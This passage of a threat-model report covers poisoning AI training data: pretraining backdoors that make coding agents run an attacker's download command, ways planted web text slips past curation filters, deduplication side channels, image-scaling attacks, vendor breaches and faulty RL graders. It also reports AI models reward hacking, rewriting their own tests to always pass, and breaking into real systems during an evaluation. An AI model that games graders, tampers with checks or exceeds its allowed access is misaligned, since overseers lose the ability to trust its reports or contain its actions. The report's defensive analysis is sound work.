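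In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor in agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so what the backdoor does can change after the model's release.

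The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. Post-training used clean data and ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One of the two triggers was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which could appear in an innocent request from an employee. The table gives the results for the file-path trigger after all post-training.

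| Model size | Prompts where at least one of 32 attempts produced the command | Single attempts that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9 percent | 10.9 percent |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7 percent | 50.9 percent |

The middle column is a fair measure of what an attacker gains, because an agent with many users has many chances to go wrong. The last column is closer to the risk in a single request. With the rare characters, the largest model's figures were much lower, at 10.5 and 1.8 percent. Scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

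The experiment also makes it harder to treat 250 documents as a general threshold. In a single run with the largest model and the rare-character trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. For 1.4 percent of prompts, the command then appeared at least once in 32 attempts. In the earlier work, a similar number of tokens reliably produced gibberish, although the researchers measured this before any post-training. A threat model should therefore specify which behaviour and which stage of training its document count applies to.

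### Why the results disagree

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also trained models on its planted comments and found that post-training removed most of the effect. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and used no trigger. The paper measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

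At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the comments raised this score by 18.6 percentage points in a base model with 65 million weights and by 19 points in one with 1.3 billion. After instruction tuning on clean data, 7.4 points remained in the smaller model, about 40 percent of the effect. Less than 15 percent remained in the two largest models (709 million and 1.3 billion weights). At the lower poisoning rates, about 18 to 21 percent of the effect remained in the 1.3-billion-weight model, but this was only two or three points. Differences that small could be noise, since the test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies.

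Larger models kept less of the planted preference but, in the agent experiment, more of the backdoor. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

A preference without a trigger affects a model's ordinary answers, which post-training adjusts. A backdoor stays inactive throughout clean post-training, so training has less opportunity to change it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs without a trigger persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. By their standard, though, a shift of two or three points might also have counted as persistent.

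The experiments also use different measures, with the preference experiment comparing the effect before and after post-training to show how much remained. That comparison makes little sense for the agents, since a base model can barely respond to a request for a command. The largest agent's score on the 32-attempt measure rose from 30 percent after pretraining to 92 percent after it was trained to follow instructions. Post-training made the backdoor usable by teaching the model the format in which the backdoor could appear.

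The format of the poison had a large effect even within a single experiment. Hu and colleagues planted the same file-path backdoor by training some models on invented chat transcripts in which an assistant issues the command, and others on ordinary documents, such as manuals and change logs, that state the rule as a fact. The largest model produced the command for 3.2 percent of prompts when trained on the transcripts and 92.7 percent when trained on the documents. The researchers suggest that the documents give the model a belief that it can apply in new settings, while training on clean conversations easily overwrites an imitated response. The more effective format is also harder to filter, because a plausible manual page is harder to recognise as poison than a fake transcript.

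The planted comments, by comparison, were short question-and-answer texts. Without the labels that marked them as dialogue, they had no effect on the largest model after instruction tuning. They also had little variety. Each comment experiment used 40 texts, so filling 0.1 percent of the largest model's training data would have required repeating each text more than 10,000 times. The agent experiment used about 500,000 documents that varied in topic and style. Variety may help a planted association survive, but none of these experiments tested its effect separately.

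### What is unknown for the largest models

The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion weights, and those post-trained with reinforcement learning had at most 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest model, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. The preference experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since attack success fell with size there. The amount of data also complicates the comparison, because all the agent models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and about 25 for the largest. Neither experiment tested a model that was both very large and trained for very long, as frontier models are.

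Frontier developers also add training stages that these experiments left out, such as the two shorter phases between Olmo 3's main pretraining and its post-training. Nobody has reported whether poison from the web survives such phases better or worse than it survives a longer run on the same data mix.

All the backdoors that survived produced something simple or fixed, such as gibberish, a copy of the prompt or a set command. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that adds a subtle flaw suited to each project it works on. That would be harder to detect and probably harder to teach with a few web pages, but no one has tried it in pretraining. A developer could learn more about how backdoors persist by planting a harmless one in a full-scale run it already planned. The extra cost would be small, but the developer might have to release the model with the backdoor still in it.

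## Text extraction, filtering and deduplication

Most of the experiments described in the last section put poisoned documents directly into a training set. If the documents were collected from the web instead, curation would remove many of them as a side effect. But developers designed curation to remove junk, not to stop attackers, so an attacker may be able to write text that gets through, or even use one of the curation steps to attack the training set.

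### What each step inspects

Public pipelines share most of their steps but differ in how they order them and how strictly they filter. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four of these pipelines in *Anti-AI in the Wild*: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline for web text, and StarCoder2 for code.

| Step | What it inspects | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter | The page's web address | Pages on blocklists |
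| Text extraction | The page's layout | Menus, advertisements and lists of links |
| Language identification | Patterns of words and letters | Pages in other languages |
| Rule-based filters | Length, punctuation, symbols and repetition | Fragments, lists and spam |
| Learned quality classifier | Resemblance to text that the developer considers good | Pages that score below a threshold |
| Deduplication | Overlap with other documents | Copies and near-copies |

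Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages in cleaner prose. None of the steps in the table checks whether a claim is true or a program works.

### How much planted text gets through

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduced a method, HALFLIFE, for estimating the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a planted item ends up in the final training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

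P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first is the chance that an attacker can put text on a page. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the 181,857 pages they checked from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as training data.

The second is the chance that the text survives extraction. In saved copies of the pages, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. After extraction, 71.9 percent of the planted comments remained.

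For the third, they ran the pages through the filters behind Olmo 3's data. The rule-based filters passed 28.8 percent, the language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what remained, which makes about 5.5 percent overall. Deduplication removed nothing more. The estimate is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.) An attacker who wants *n* documents in the training set has to try *n* / P(include) pages. For the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, that is about 190,000 pages, or 167,000 at the higher figure.

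These numbers are for pages chosen at random. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Most pages that fail the language filter presumably aren't in English, so an attacker who posted only on English pages could avoid most of that loss. If the other rates stayed the same, about 2,600 comments would be enough.

A page that shows comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23 percent, let people post without an account. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested posting on their own copies of WordPress with default settings rather than on live websites, so the estimate leaves out moderators and many spam filters. The estimate also describes a single public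 pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends largely on the article above it.

A developer could therefore treat comments separately from the rest of the page. Stripping them during extraction would reduce P(captured) to nearly zero, but would discard a lot of useful discussion. Less drastically, a developer could apply stricter filters to comments, or flag pages where new comments appeared between two crawls.

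HALFLIFE can also rule out a route of attack, such as advertising. An attacker could buy space on thousands of sites without asking their owners, but the saved pages contain almost no advertising text. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, when an automated advertisement is usually an empty placeholder. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots.

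The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Three quarters of the ad slots held an embedded page, whose contents the extractor couldn't read. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, all of it Google's automatic suggestions or stray code. P(captured) is therefore close to zero for automated advertisements, however many the attacker buys. The researchers did not test sponsored articles, which site owners publish as ordinary text.

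### Text and code that look right but are wrong

Some people already serve bad data to crawlers on purpose. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners who object to AI crawlers can forward the crawlers' requests to it, so the crawlers receive its output instead of the site's pages.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. Of the 164 code samples they checked, 66.5 percent had at least one defect, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. StarCoder2's filters passed 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 percent of files taken directly from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the defect rate, which was 65.2 percent among the checked samples that passed.

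However, StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories and Poison Fountain serves web pages, so the result shows what would happen if someone uploaded the poisoned code to GitHub. At least one other tool already uploads poisoned code there. The annotators also checked only Poison Fountain's output, so the study doesn't establish how much worse it is than ordinary code, which has bugs too.

The results for text varied much more between pipelines. C4's filters passed 50.8 percent of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's 13.0 percent and DCLM-baseline's 0.1 percent. C4 passed 46.8 percent of ordinary crawled English pages and FineWeb passed 33.2 percent. Most of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain text came from a rule that requires most words in a document to contain a letter, which is not a test for poisoning. Poison Fountain mostly imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and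 symbols. FineWeb kept only 0.3 percent of genuine technical documentation, so an attacker who wrote plain prose would probably get more text through.

A page's punctuation can affect whether it passes a filter more than its meaning does. The researchers also generated pages of incoherent text with a program that picks each word from those that tend to follow the previous ones. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9 percent of these pages when the paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4 percent when they didn't.

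A little of this material has already reached real datasets. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve generated text to crawlers. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, 55 from a blogger's homemade equivalent, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers also scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb's released dataset and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. Text from Poison Fountain couldn't have been included, because the dataset ends in June 2025, before the service started.

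This shows that generated nonsense can pass through a real pipeline, but the amounts are tiny and the researchers trained no models on it. Poison Fountain also seems poorly suited to planting a specific belief or backdoor. Every defect the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, so a model would have no repeated falsehood to learn from. At a much larger scale, it might make a model somewhat less accurate. The lack of repetition makes the poison hard to trace, because a developer can't search the dataset for a known string.

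Poison designed for a precise effect can be much easier to filter. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained on their data. They chose a secret prompt and response, then taught a model to connect them without including either in the training data. The researchers searched for strings of tokens whose gradients would push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as the secret's. In symbols, they maximised

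cos(g_secret, g_poison)

where g_secret is the gradient that the secret pair would produce and g_poison is the gradient of the planted text. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so training on the planted text has much the same effect as training on the secret itself.

The attack required poisoning less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the secret response then ranked so high among the model's predictions that the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. A developer who searched the data for the secret would find nothing. But the planted strings were garbled, and a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated them all as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make the text look natural, so a more careful attacker might produce strings that pass the classifier.

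The filters caught *Winter Soldier*'s text but missed Poison Fountain's code because they measure how closely a document resembles good writing or well-formed code, not whether it is correct. Checking correctness usually requires outside facts or a test run. For example, one Poison Fountain program records "nothing" when a value is present and tries to record the value when there is none. Every function call in it is legal, so a reader has to follow the logic to see the mistake.

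Automating that kind of reading is difficult. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the annotators' definitions and asked them to label the same samples. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Some models estimated the overall defect rate about right but flagged the wrong documents, which would make them useless for filtering. A better model might do well, since none of the six was among the strongest of 2026, but running it over trillions of tokens would be expensive. Code is easier to test, because developers can check that the functions it calls exist and run it where possible.

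### Fooling a quality classifier

A learned quality classifier can give bad text a good score. DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the crawl. It also scored 89.7 percent of the output of Iocaine, another crawler trap, above the threshold, although Iocaine's pages contain only titles, metadata and links. In the full pipeline, the language and rule-based filters removed all of Iocaine's pages before they reached the classifier. A developer who dropped those simpler filters in favor of the classifier would lose some protection.

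Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested poisoned examples from three published attacks that had changed models' behaviour. The examples survived processing about as often as their clean originals, with rates within 6.4 percentage points.

These tests used existing text and did not search for wording that would score well. GPT-4.1 did search for such wording in the comment experiment, with little success, but it could change only a small part of each page. An attacker who wrote the whole page would have more control. If the page scored well, a pipeline that repeats high-scoring material, as Olmo 3's did, might also train on it several times. Neither study tested such an attack.

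### Using deduplication to delete or detect records

Deduplication limits attackers who repeat the same text. The blogger's crawler trap served the same pages under many addresses, so Common Crawl's 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. An attacker can avoid deduplication by varying the text, which language models make easy.

Deduplication lets one person's data affect whether another person's data stays in the training set. Some tools keep one copy of a duplicated record, while others delete every copy. When a tool deletes every copy, anyone who has a copy of a record can get the original removed by planting a duplicate.

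In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this effect for membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training set. Their attacker plants a copy of a picture with a wrong label. If the original is in the set, the tool deletes both, so the model never learns the wrong label. Otherwise, the copy stays and the model learns it. The attacker then gives the trained model the picture and checks how strongly it favours the wrong label.

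The researchers tested the attack on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It identified 98 percent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.01 percent of other pictures. Without deduplication, the best attack they tried identified 6.3 percent at the same false positive rate.

Keeping one copy of each exact duplicate reduced the attack's success to 40.9 percent, because the attacker's copy then survives about half the time even when the original is present. Many tools also remove near-duplicates, and an attacker can do better against these by planting several altered copies of the target. The tool in the experiment treated two pictures as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9. The researchers made eight altered pictures, each designed to have a similarity of 0.9 to the target but only 0.9² = 0.81 to one another, so the tool removes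 most of them if the target is present and keeps them all if it isn't. This raised the attack's success to 90.4 percent, even though the tool always kept one picture.

The attack also undermines differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can noticeably change the model. Its guarantee assumes that adding one person's record changes the training set by one record, but with deduplication, adding that record can remove several others.

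The experiments used a popular open-source tool, imagededup, with its default settings, but the researchers trained the models themselves and applied no other filter. With data from the web, however, a planted copy might be missing from the training set for reasons other than deduplication. If only a small fraction of planted items normally survive curation, the attacker can infer almost nothing from the absence of one. The paper also describes a text version of the attack, which could reveal a diagnosis on a medical form if the attacker knows the surrounding wording, but reports no test of it. The paper's attack on a live product, GitHub Copilot, exploited a filter on the product's output, not deduplication.

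Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to deduplicate, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated records. Keeping one copy of a duplicated record is safer than deleting every copy, although the surviving copy may be the attacker's.

### Pictures that change when resized

Image models usually need pictures of a fixed size, so training software shrinks larger ones. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter a large picture almost invisibly so that it turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. Many scaling methods calculate each pixel of the small picture from only a few pixels of the large one, and the attacker needs to change only those. If S is the original picture and T the small picture the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ such that

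scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling to hide poison from people who review training data. In one experiment, the trigger was a black square. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and altered some so that the square appeared clearly only when the software reduced them to 32 by 32. With 5 percent of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not make the backdoor less effective. A careful reviewer might notice some odd noise in the large pictures where the square would appear, but the two detection methods available at the time failed to find the hidden squares.

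The experiment used the default scaling method in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, but did not test a real company's pipeline. The attacker has to know the scaling method and the network's input image size. An insider would know both, and an outsider could often guess them if the trainer relied on default settings.

Defences have improved since then. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) reported one that prevents every variant of the attack. An account of that work by the German research institute BIFOLD, *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, adds that a few scaling methods resist the attack without an added defence. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later found that most such defences failed when the attacker also exploited weaknesses in the model itself, but it studied attacks that query a model, so it provides little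 evidence about hidden training data. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected changes to a whole picture, even when the attacker adapted to the detector, and reported strong results for changes to small areas.

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the earlier defence, Rieck said nobody had reported a real attack of this kind. As a simple precaution, trainers can also have reviewers look at the pictures after the software has shrunk them.

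## Vendors of labels, expert data and reinforcement learning environments

Text planted on a random web page has roughly a one in 800 chance of reaching a training set built like Olmo 3's. An item bought from a data vendor has a much better chance, because the developer bought it to train on. A hostile worker paid by the vendor therefore needs to produce far fewer bad items than someone posting comments on web pages.

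Vendors sell sample answers, rankings of a model's outputs, and reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An RL environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader, such as a software project with a bug and a set of tests. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Who does the work

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing used to sell mainly human-labeled data but now also sell environments, as do specialised startups. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Some environments come from volunteers. Prime Intellect runs an open hub for environments and used many crowdsourced ones to train its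 model INTELLECT-3.

Several parties may handle an item before it reaches the developer.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Individual worker | Instructions and assigned items | Their own answers, rankings or tasks |
| Reviewer | The work of many workers | Which items pass, and corrections to them |
| Labor platform or subcontractor | Workers' identities and everything they submit | Who gets work, and any item before delivery |
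| Main vendor | Customers' instructions, sometimes from several competitors | The whole delivery |
| Environment builder | The tasks and the grader | Code that will run on the customer's machines |

Workers often don't know which company's model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. This makes it harder for a worker to target a particular developer, but doesn't protect against a worker willing to affect any model. Environment builders don't always know how customers use their products either. Barber and Denain found that some customers collect successful attempts and train on them as sample answers, so a faulty grader can also corrupt training data used outside RL.

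Builders can sell the same environment to several developers, and an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. A flaw in a shared environment can therefore affect models from several competing developers.

### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The companies affected included Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Mercor confirmed the attack on 31 March, according to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from a law firm seeking clients.

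*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as Mercor's customers. Mercor told Nolan it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by a hack, but didn't answer her questions about what the hackers had taken. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

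The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) divides the four terabytes into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. These figures come from court filings and from the hackers, who had an incentive to exaggerate. Customers worried more about their instructions to workers than about the volume of data, because competitors could learn from the instructions how they train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, a spokesperson confirmed in a Wall Street Journal report cited by PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, whose claims it disputes.

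In a closing statement on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said the attack had exposed sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. According to one lawsuit, more than 40,000 people were affected. Both could be right, since 40,000 is 0.8 percent of five million. Mercor also said the attack had very little effect on customers' information because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It added that all frontier labs had since increased their work with the company. The statement doesn't name Meta or address the four terabytes.

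No public evidence indicates that anyone altered training data. Mercor discussed only exposed information in its statement, and Lapsus$ claimed only to have stolen data. This is weak reassurance because a stolen key that lets someone copy a dataset may also let them overwrite it, and Mercor didn't say whether investigators had looked for changes. A customer who had kept hashes of earlier deliveries could check those files for changes, but not work still in progress at the vendor.

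The security firm Halborn argues that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help attackers poison it. This is plausible because leaked instructions would show what kind of item reviewers accept, but Halborn gives no example of such an attack.

### Other leaks from vendors

In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large labeling vendor, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the journalists reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Someone who changed a labeling instruction could have made hundreds of honest workers produce the same wrong answer, though TechRepublic reports no such change.

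A vendor can also become a confidentiality risk when its ownership changes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI cut ties with Scale days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder, although OpenAI had already been reducing its use of the company.

Developers also send their users' data to vendors. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. The claim is unproven, but a threat model should list any user conversations that a vendor's reviewers can read.

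### Bad work, false identities and hidden chatbots

The best-documented integrity failures at vendors involve people who wanted to be paid for little work. Scale's "Bulba Experts" program was supposed to provide qualified specialists to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. The documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors said that nobody verified degrees and that some banned workers returned by disguising their location. One former manager said the company once assigned 800 spammers to their team.

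Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery. The documents don't show whether this is true, because they describe what workers submitted, not what Google trained on.

The errors in such spam, like Poison Fountain's defects, are rarely consistent with one another, so the spam makes a poor targeted attack. But someone who wanted to plant 250 bad answers could have used the same weaknesses. At ten answers a day per account, this would take one person with a single account five working weeks, or five colluding accounts one week.

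If many workers paste their questions into the same chatbot without disclosing it, the buyer can receive that chatbot's errors repeatedly, under the names of different experts, even if no worker means to corrupt the data. Supervisors on the Bulba project were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to recognise ChatGPT's writing. Such tools can wrongly flag human writing and may miss chatbot output that a worker has reworded.

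The Mercor breach could make impersonation easier. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen data appears to include workers' identity documents, faces and voices. A fraudster with all three could pass many hiring checks as a qualified doctor. As of June, Mercor had found no evidence that the data had been used fraudulently.

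### How a faulty grader teaches the wrong behaviour

In RL, the grader's score takes the place of a correct answer. Common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task. In simplified form, they adjust the model in proportion to

A = r − r̄

where r is the score of one attempt and r̄ is the average over all attempts at the task. A positive A makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

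An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately weak grader. The model must produce a string of 12 digits, each 1 or 2, but the grader checks only the last two. A random guess has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right and a 1 in 4 chance of passing. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, two are wrong but end in the right digits, and four fail. The average score is 0.5, so the correct attempts and the lucky ones both get an advantage (score minus average) of +0.5. Training reinforces them equally, even though the full solution takes more work.

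The effect can be strongest on hard tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the only passing attempt in 64 is a cheat, its advantage A is 63/64, almost the maximum, and each honest attempt's is −1/64. Researchers call exploiting a grader in this way reward hacking.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often graders accept wrong work. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, Rajan had an AI model try to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. He then compared each passing patch with the original developers' fix on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 percent.

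These rates are high partly because the attacker could see some of the real fix. When it could not, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32 percent. Some of the differences may also be harmless. Even so, the rates increased from one model to the next, so a grader that is adequate for one generation of models can be too weak for the following one.

Rajan also examined recorded solutions that the team behind SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, had already used to fine-tune a model. All of them had passed their tests. Of 873 that he checked, 19.4 percent differed from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described. One AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong. A second was stricter, and 10.5 percent were judged wrong by at least one of the two. No person checked these judgments. One solution recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed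 security checks from code that issues login tokens, so the model was trained on a vulnerability that nobody had planted.

It is less clear how much such errors harm the finished model. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in coding environments led to misbehaviour elsewhere, but also an experiment in which leaky tests changed scores on new programming problems by only 0.20 points. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a score on new problems may be a poor measure of how readily a model cheats.

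### Tampered environments

A hostile supplier could introduce the same kind of flaw on purpose, and a reviewer would find it hard to tell from an oversight. *Bait* (2026) considers a customer who uploads their own environment to a company that runs RL for them. The environment mixes ordinary tasks with harmful requests and gives high scores for complying with the harmful ones. Whether the customer does this deliberately or by accident, the model can lose its safety training.

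An attacker can also compromise training without tampering with the grader. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a malicious developer of a robotics simulator plants a backdoor by subtly changing how the simulated world responds to the robot's actions, while the trainer calculates the rewards outside the simulator. *Fox in the Henhouse* poisons training through a ready-made agent that the victim's agent practises with. The attack corrupted only 3 percent of the data, and its peak success rate was above 90 percent. Both experiments used conventional RL, so they are better evidence that such attacks are possible against language models than of how often they would succeed.

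*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a closer case for language models. Developers often train a new agent on recordings of a stronger one, called the teacher. The attacker puts a trigger into the environment where the teacher works, so the teacher produces poisoned recordings. In one setup, this affected 200 of about 4,000 recordings. The developer made those recordings in-house, so a check that covered only purchased data would have missed them.

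### Why an environment needs a code review

Buyers often receive an environment as a container, a package with the programs and files it needs to run. It may include a simulated website, setup scripts and the grader, all of which run on the buyer's machines. A malicious script could steal credentials or run normally until a certain date. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) lists environment wrappers, the code that connects an environment to the training software, as a place where an attacker could insert a backdoor. The paper defines the compromise as beginning when the trainer adopts the component, before training starts.

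Environments that run in containers still need this review. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes isolation for running untrusted agent code, which protects the host from the model, but the buyer also can't assume the environment itself is safe. A reviewer should read the setup scripts and grader, list the files and network addresses the environment uses, and first run it on an isolated machine without credentials.

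A misconfigured network can cause harm even when no one is hostile. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models reached the internet from, or while working with, an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing partner. While looking for hidden text in a simulated hacking exercise, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. They had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the environment's configuration allowed it. These were evaluations, but a training environment with the same mistake could cause the same damage, and training would reward the break-in if the grader counted it as a success.

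The review also has to cover what the model can see and change. An early version of the environment in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) leaked answers through extra information in its prompt. A simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 before the developers fixed the leak and 0.296 afterward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model write access to its own tests, and it replaced them with statements that always passed. They noted that restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler than correcting this behaviour inside the model.

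### What a random audit can find

A buyer who can't inspect everything can review a random sample. If a delivery contains *n* bad items, the buyer samples a share *a* of all items, and reviewers recognise a share *d* of the bad items they see, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − a × d)ⁿ

If a dataset contains 250 bad items and perfect reviewers audit a random 1 percent of it, the probability that they catch at least one bad item is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If reviewers recognise only one in ten of the bad items they see, the probability falls to 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 percent.

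| Share of items audited | Reviewers recognise all bad items | Half | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 92 percent | 71 percent | 22 percent |
| 5 percent | over 99.9 percent | 99.8 percent | 71 percent |
| 10 percent | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent | 92 percent |

Making reviewers ten times better at recognising bad items has the same effect as auditing ten times as many items. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the attack. Reviewers would notice gibberish almost every time, but might accept a plausible answer that subtly favours one company.

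An audit works as a defence only if the buyer can find out who wrote a suspicious item and inspect that person's other work. A 1 percent audit of 100,000 items covers 1,000 and would include two or three of the 250 planted ones. If honest workers make mistakes in 5 percent of items, the same audit also turns up about 50 ordinary errors. A reviewer who corrects each error and moves on would fix the planted items in the sample and leave the rest.

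Environments need a different sampling plan. One simulated office application can support hundreds of tasks, so 250 bad tasks may all depend on one tampered grader. A buyer who inspects a random 1 percent of the environments has a 1 percent chance of inspecting the one that contains that grader. Environments are expensive enough that it makes sense to review the shared code in all of them and sample only the individual tasks.

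### Redundancy, hidden tests, access and contracts

Redundancy means giving the same item to several workers and comparing their answers. Suppose colluding workers hold a share *f* of the accounts, and three randomly chosen workers vote on each item. The colluders win when they have at least two of the three votes, which happens with probability

3f²(1 − f) + f³

Colluders who hold 5 percent of accounts control about 0.7 percent of items when three workers vote on each label, compared with 5 percent without voting. In a project of 100,000 items, that is still about 725, though only those on the colluders' subject are useful to them. The calculation fails if workers can choose their own items, or if the three supposedly independent workers all consult the same chatbot.

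Voting suits rankings and simple labels better than long answers, because two good experts may write different answers to the same question. For RL tasks, a vendor can have a second person solve the task without seeing the first solution. This confirms that the task is possible, but it doesn't show that the grader rejects wrong solutions.

Vendors also mix in hidden test items whose answers they already know. These catch people who answer at random or lack the expertise they claimed. They rarely catch a poisoner who does careful work on everything except the few items they want to corrupt. The test items also stop being useful when workers share them or a vendor leaks its project files.

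Hidden tests are more powerful for graders, because a buyer can run known wrong solutions as often as it likes. *Gaia2* (2026) tests its grader with correct solutions and with altered versions, where the changes either should or shouldn't affect the verdict. This approach doesn't cover every failure. During RL, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which confused the language model judge, and the developers had to add a style check.

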